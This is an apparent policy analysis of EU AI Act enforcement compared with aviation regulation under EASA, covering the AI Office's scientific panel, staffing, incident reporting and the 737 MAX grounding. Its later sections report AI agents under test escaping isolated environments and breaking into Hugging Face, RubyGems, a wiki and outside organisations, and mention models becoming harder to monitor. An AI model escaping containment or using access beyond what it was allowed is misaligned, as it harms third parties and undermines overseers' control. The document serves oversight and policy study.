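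Most members work at universities, but others work at independent research organisations, which can have close professional ties to developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study of covert behaviour in its models. Excluding everyone with such experience would deprive the panel of some of the people who know most about testing advanced models, so public declarations and exclusion from particular cases are a more practical safeguard.

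The panel's relationship with the Commission is less clear. On 5 November 2026 the list of members still included Abate, who had by then been appointed the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The list may have been out of date. But if the same person advises the Office from inside and sits on the panel meant to warn it, the panel is slightly less independent of the Office, though the main legal concern is independence from providers.

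### Qualified alerts

The panel's strongest power is issuing a qualified alert. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give reasons. A simple majority of the panel must approve it.

The Commission can then use its formal powers over the provider or classify the model as having systemic risk. Classification could be useful when a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations turns out to be unusually capable, because its provider would have had no duty to notify the Commission and a panel member might notice the model's abilities first.

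An alert allows the Commission to act but does not require it to. Much of its effect would probably come from the written record, because if the Commission did nothing and the model later caused serious harm, the Commission would have to explain why it had disregarded a majority of its own experts.

The panel may have trouble obtaining the evidence for an alert. It cannot demand documents from a company. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can ask the Commission to request them if at least a third of the members agree (20 when all 60 seats are filled). The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse it. If it does, members might suspect a problem from published research but be unable to see the company's own test results. The Office cannot stop them from voting for an alert, but they might lack the information to make it convincing.

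The panel cannot fine a company, restrict a model or open an investigation. It also cannot start a formal evaluation on its own, although the Commission can appoint members to carry one out. It has a chair, a vice-chair and a secretariat, and it can pay members for particular tasks, but it has no permanent technical staff.

### The panel's first six months

The panel held its first regular meeting before enforcement began in August, and chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. They also discussed the prospect of self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor what models do.

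The panel's leaders introduced its work to the Commission's other two advisory bodies. They met the Advisory Forum on 16 November, Uuk reports. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh presented to the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

The panel first met in person at its second regular meeting, on 23 November. The AI Office described its enforcement work so far and the areas in which it wanted scientific advice. Members could also propose their own topics for discussion with the Office. They then worked out the scope of their first projects, on evaluations; cyber risk; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation and wider social risks.

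The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have already influenced a case, which is a respectable result for part-time advisers in their first six months. But the panel was still deciding what its main projects should cover almost four months after enforcement began. The European Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention any qualified alert.

### Advisers at EASA

EASA also has outside scientific advisers, but uses them differently. It set up its Scientific Committee in 2022 to advise the Executive Director on science and emerging technologies. According to EASA, the committee has a small number of internationally recognised experts and focuses on areas that could affect the expertise the agency will need. Its latest annual report recommends quantum technologies as a possible subject. The committee does not need to help certify ordinary aircraft, because EASA's own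 specialists do that.

The AI Office's advisory panel advises on both current and future cases. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects. EASA would mostly refer comparable questions to its permanent staff.

Outside experts advising the AI Office also have less influence over the result than specialists at EASA. A dissatisfied EASA specialist can hold up a certificate, whereas a panel member worried about an AI model has to persuade 30 colleagues to support an alert, and the Commission can still decide not to act. This difference exists mainly because the law does not require AI models to have the AI Office's approval.

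Outside experts have some advantages. A panel of 60 covers more subjects than the safety unit could, and researchers who still publish are more likely to know the latest methods. They are also freer to disagree with the Office because their careers do not depend on it. EASA's approach suits a field in which most new designs resemble earlier ones, whereas the AI Office may need to find a specialist in an entirely new kind of risk at short notice. It still needs enough permanent staff to turn the specialist's advice into a case that would hold up in court.

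### Would an agency find it easier to hire?

An agency would escape some of the AI Office's difficulties, but it would still be subject to EU staff law.

| Difficulty | Would separate status help? |
|---|---|
| Salaries far below those at AI companies | No, agencies use the same pay scales |
| EU citizenship requirement | No, the same basic rule applies |
| Slow recruitment | Perhaps, if the agency ran simpler procedures |
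| Contracts limited to six years | Yes, if the agency received enough temporary posts |
| No income from fees | Only if legislators introduced fees |
| Few specialists in Europe | No |
| Location in Brussels | Perhaps, if the agency had its seat in a city with more AI researchers |

Longer contracts are the clearest benefit of an agency. It could offer an engineer a fixed-term post that might become permanent, as EASA does. But the Commission could also give the AI Office more temporary or permanent posts if Parliament and the Council provided for them in the budget. In the 2026 amendments, they asked the Commission to give the Office permanent staff with technical expertise, and the jobs planned for 2027 only partly meet that request.

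Supporters of a separate digital agency, including Bruegel, also favour funding it through fees. EASA's experience shows that fees can pay for a large technical staff, but legislators can introduce them without creating an agency. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines already pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Parliament and the Council could add a similar fee to the AI Act and keep the Office within the Commission.

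Moving out of Brussels might attract some researchers, but governments usually bargain over where to put EU agencies and do not always choose the city with the most suitable workforce. An agency also has to pay for services that the AI Office shares with the rest of the Commission. EASA's 2026 budget includes €14.0 million for buildings and €22.9 million for information technology. A smaller agency would spend less, but it would still have to recruit its own finance, personnel and legal staff at the same time as engineers.

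Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best evidence that legal separation is not the main issue. It is part of a government department, yet it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can pay more than ordinary civil service salaries and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It began with £100 million.

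The comparison is limited because the institute does not enforce any law, so it needs fewer lawyers and can concentrate on research, which many scientists prefer to drafting information requests. But higher pay and open recruitment would help a regulator as well. The EU could make exceptions to its normal pay scales for a few dozen model evaluators, whether they worked for the Commission or for an agency. Paying 40 of them €1 million a year each would cost €40 million, less than EASA's annual subsidy from the EU. It would be harder to persuade Parliament and the Council to let a technical specialist earn several times as much as the President of the Commission.

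## Incident reporting and the response to failures

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the EU must report safety problems even when nobody gets hurt, and EASA can ground an aircraft type within days of an accident. The AI Office learns of failures mainly from the companies responsible for them, and the law is unclear about which failures those companies must report. The Office's first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

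### Occurrence reporting in aviation

Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 covers "occurrences", meaning events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if nobody deals with them. Certain people have a personal duty to report them, including captains, air traffic controllers, and staff who design, build or maintain aircraft. A separate list sets out what they must report, such as near-collisions, smoke in the cabin and serious structural damage.

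Someone who must report an aviation incident normally has 72 hours to inform their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it sends the preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Companies that EASA has certified report to EASA, and others report to their national authority. People can also report problems voluntarily. For example, a flight attendant might report a confusing emergency checklist before anything goes wrong.

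The regulation protects people who report, because a mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt may be the only person who knows about it. Employers must not punish staff on the basis of a report. Authorities normally do not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through a report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or reckless disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The aviation industry calls this approach "just culture".

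EASA and the national authorities store the reports in a shared database, the European Central Repository, without the names of the people involved. It receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year. Since 2023 the authorities have had to rate the risk of each occurrence by a common method. Similar reports of a faulty valve from several countries can reveal a design defect that a single report might not, and can lead to an airworthiness directive.

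### Accident investigators

National authorities, not EASA, investigate aviation accidents in the EU. Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 requires each member state to have a safety investigation authority that is independent of aviation regulators and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work. France's is the BEA and Germany's is the BFU. Their investigators can examine the wreckage, secure the flight recorders and question witnesses. Their job is to prevent further accidents, while the courts decide who is to blame.

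EASA can send advisers to an investigation, but they work under the investigator in charge. The investigating authority should publish its final report within a year if possible. It can address non-binding safety recommendations to EASA, which has 90 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing.

Separating accident investigators from the regulator is important because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. An investigator who worked for EASA might hesitate to conclude that EASA had approved an unsafe design, and the public might not believe a report that cleared the agency.

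### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how EASA's system can fail and how forcefully EASA can act afterwards. The FAA, the US regulator, certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate the same month. The design included MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

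EASA did not examine MCAS closely during validation, because Boeing had not presented it as a critical system. This is a weakness of any risk-based method. EASA decides what to check partly from the manufacturer's description of what is new and dangerous, so if that description is wrong, EASA may not check the dangerous part. In this case EASA also relied on the FAA, which had delegated much of its own checking to Boeing employees.

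On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The fault involved in the crash had also occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. The crew of that flight regained control but left important details out of the maintenance log, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that reminded crews how to respond to such a fault and also applied in Europe. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software.

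An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. EASA grounded the type in Europe on the evening of 12 March, after Britain, France, Germany and others had already barred it from their airspace. Nobody had yet read the flight recorders, but EASA acted because it could not rule out that the crash had a similar cause to that of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it the next day.

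EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return:

- EASA itself had to approve Boeing's design changes, without delegating this to the FAA.
- EASA had to complete its own, broader review of the design.
- Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough.
- Pilots had to receive adequate training.

EASA looked beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight controls, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, but EASA waited until 27 January 2021. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and had limited how far the software could move the controls. Airlines had to install the changes, train pilots in a simulator and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Some of EASA's conditions differed from the FAA's. For example, EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning and temporarily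 banned some high-precision landing approaches.

The aircraft was therefore out of service in Europe for more than 22 months. EASA could not undo its 2017 reliance on the FAA, but its own staff and legal powers allowed it to disagree with the FAA in 2019 and 2020. But it did so only after a second crash, although pilots had already received an official warning.

### What AI providers must report

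Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". As of July 2025, only China and the EU had such reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The Act's definition of a serious incident fits models poorly. Legislators wrote it for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from a legal research institute, explains. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

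- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An AI agent could steal a company's private data without causing any of these, particularly if "property" means physical objects, as LawAI thinks it does in the rules for systems. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Neither document binds the courts, but a provider that ignores them takes a considerable risk, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

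The Code also sets deadlines, which run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, attributes the first two deadlines to the Act, but they come only from the Code. A company that has not signed the Code must work out what "undue delay" means. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and give users and other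 outsiders a way to report them.

These deadlines are similar to those in aviation, where the two 72-hour periods add up to six days. The rules differ more in what people have to report. An airline must report that two aircraft passed too close to each other, even if both landed safely. An AI company has no clear duty to report an agent that escaped from its test environment but did no harm, so the AI Office may miss the warning signs most useful for preventing a serious incident.

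The duty to report also falls on different people. An aircraft mechanic must report a problem personally, even if a manager thinks it is trivial. At an AI company, the duty falls on the provider, so an engineer who spots something worrying can leave the decision to lawyers or executives.

US state laws have a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three of the categories require actual harm. The fourth covers deception by a model against its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The paper points out that a company may need an investigation to know whether an incident meets that condition, even though reporting is meant to help start one.

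### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has three other channels for learning about problems, each for different people and products. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but only to complain about AI systems that the Office exclusively supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, people should not use it for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Downstream providers can complain about those breaches through a separate channel. Both kinds of complainant must identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

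Neither of the two complaint channels is open to victims of a rogue model simply because it harmed them. A company attacked by AI agents can formally complain about the model only if it also builds products on that model. It can still write to the AI Office, but the Act gives it no special right to do so.

People who work with AI providers, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, can use the whistleblower tool anonymously and in any official EU language. The Commission opened the tool in November 2025, as Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and presented it alongside the new channels in August 2026. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so users had to rely on the tool's confidentiality for about the first eight months.

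This protection resembles aviation's, but using the AI tool means accusing an employer of breaking the law, which is a much bigger step than filling in a routine form about a mistake. Aviation gets so many reports partly because reporting is an ordinary part of the job.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that should have been isolated. About 1,200 agents got onto the internet, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

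According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. In aviation, a similar escape from control during a test would probably have been a reportable occurrence in May, although a report would not necessarily have stopped the testing.

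Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took responsibility five days later. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, an MEP who co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did formally report it to the AI Office. Both accounts could be true, since neither gives the date of the report. If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement on 21 July, the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 26 July.

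In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI did not formally report the incident, and independent researchers made it public on 11 September. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. LawAI mentions a third case, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, and says OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported it to the Office.

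News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a further incident to the Commission. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages on it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

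OpenAI therefore seems to have reported its most serious known incident and left out at least one other. That would be defensible under the Act's narrow definition, but the AI Office learned from journalists and outside researchers about problems that an aviation authority would expect the company to report.

### Did the AI Act cover models under test?

The agents ran on at least two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. The other, which played the larger part, was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

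LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act. A provider must report an incident that its model caused even indirectly, so the duty applies even though the internal model did more. The report must also describe the internal model, because omitting it would leave out most of what happened. This argument about reporting is persuasive, but it applies only because a model on the market took part.

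The Act's exemption for research and development does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned an isolated test, but the agents turned it into something closer to a real-world test. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He said the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover such incidents.

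OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for its earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's reporting or risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

### The Commission's response

Critics thought the Commission was slow from the start. In late July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described Europe's response as "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission was in contact with the companies but did not yet have the power to demand answers.

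The AI Office's first formal requests in late August covered a wide range of companies. Among other things, the Office asked whether they tested models in environments the models could not escape, Constantin reports. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

The next day Regnier gave the warning about recalls and said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. A few days earlier, Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, had told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models and could ultimately only impose fines. Article 93 shows that Regnier was right about the law. But Scannell had a practical point, since people may still be able to get a withdrawn model elsewhere online.

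A recall would also have done little about the model mainly responsible in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had never offered it to the public. A useful order would have changed how OpenAI tests its models, for example by requiring stronger isolation or an automatic stop after an alert. The Commission can require a provider to reduce systemic risk, but an order about testing would raise the same dispute over the research exemption.

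In October the Commission formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission said in November that its questions covered every time a model had breached containment, not only these two cases. It also wanted to know whether any of these incidents affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

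The request for a full list of containment breaches was sensible. It should give the AI Office some of the information that routine reporting would have provided, but only from two companies and only once. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

### How quickly the two regulators acted

| | 737 MAX | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | First crash, 29 October 2018 | Models under test reach the internet, late May 2026 |
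| Event that led to action | Second crash, 10 March 2019 | OpenAI takes responsibility, 21 July 2026 |
| First known formal step after that event | Grounding, 12 March 2019 | Request about the incidents, by 9 October 2026 |
| Time between the two | 2 days | Up to 80 days |
| Result | Return to service, 27 January 2021 | No order or fine by 6 December 2026 |

EASA looks far quicker, but the comparison depends heavily on the starting date. EASA grounded the 737 MAX 134 days after the aircraft's first crash. By 6 December, 138 days had passed since OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in. The Commission also had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of its 80 days.

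The two cases differ in other ways that affect how quickly a regulator responds. The crashes killed 346 people, whereas nobody is known to have died because of the break-in. Any 737 MAX in the air might have had the same fault, so every day of delay put passengers at risk. The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI explained it. EASA also had a simple measure that was certain to prevent further crashes, which was to ground the aircraft. The AI Office first had to find out what had happened inside a private company, and possibly which of its models the law covered.

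Each is also a single, unusual case, so neither reliably indicates how fast the regulator would act next time. The 737 MAX was among the most closely watched safety failures in aviation history, and EASA takes far longer over many ordinary defects. The break-in happened just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Still, the comparison suggests that EASA can act before it knows the cause, while the Commission has so far sought answers before acting.

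### What the AI Office could adopt without becoming an agency

The EU could broaden incident reporting by changing the rules, without creating a new institution. LawAI proposes that the AI Office clarify in its guidelines that serious incidents include attacks by a model and near-misses that reveal a materially higher systemic risk. The Commission could publish such guidelines fairly quickly. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to remove any doubt that near-misses are reportable, or to cover models that companies use only internally. They could also require individual engineers to report incidents, as aviation law requires mechanics to do.

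The near-miss rule would need a threshold. Agents constantly try forbidden things in tests, and testers often want them to, so a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm the AI Office with reports. A duty to report whenever a model escapes the environment meant to contain it would be easier to apply, because a company would not first have to decide how dangerous the escape was. It would also have covered OpenAI's discovery in late May.

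Protection for reporters could also come from legislation or guidance. LawAI suggests a "safe harbour" like aviation's, under which providers would not face sanctions for incidents they report. In a weaker version, the Commission would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The weaker version seems more suitable for companies, because aviation's protection is mainly meant for individuals who make honest mistakes. An AI company that knowingly cut corners on security should not escape a fine by filing a report on time. Engineers who report such problems to the company or the AI Office have a stronger claim to full protection.

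The Commission could run a shared incident database itself. Its Joint Research Centre managed the software for aviation's occurrence reports until EASA took over in 2021. An AI database would start with far fewer reports, and companies would want to keep their security details secret. But other developers could learn from even a short description of how a model escaped its test environment, since they may be running similar tests.

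The law already lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases. To do so within two days, it would need technical staff who understand the model, a procedure for getting a commissioner's approval at short notice, and a willingness to act on incomplete evidence. Because EASA is a separate agency, its director can sign a directive without consulting politicians. The Commission could get some of the same benefit by authorising a senior official to order short-term restrictions.

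The AI Office cannot provide independent investigation by itself. After the break-in, OpenAI published its own account, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a brief independent investigation. METR has no legal power to demand evidence or question witnesses. The Commission does, but it investigates to enforce the law, so a company has a strong reason to answer through its lawyers. The Commission would also have to judge its own supervision, such as whether it should have asked about test environments before July.

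The scientific panel could take on part of the work of investigating AI incidents if legislators gave it staff and its own right to obtain documents. A small separate body would be closer to the aviation model. It could preserve a company's records after an incident, interview engineers in confidence and publish its findings without deciding on fines. A separate investigator would still be needed if the AI Office became an agency. EASA is already an agency, and EU law assigns accident investigations to other bodies.
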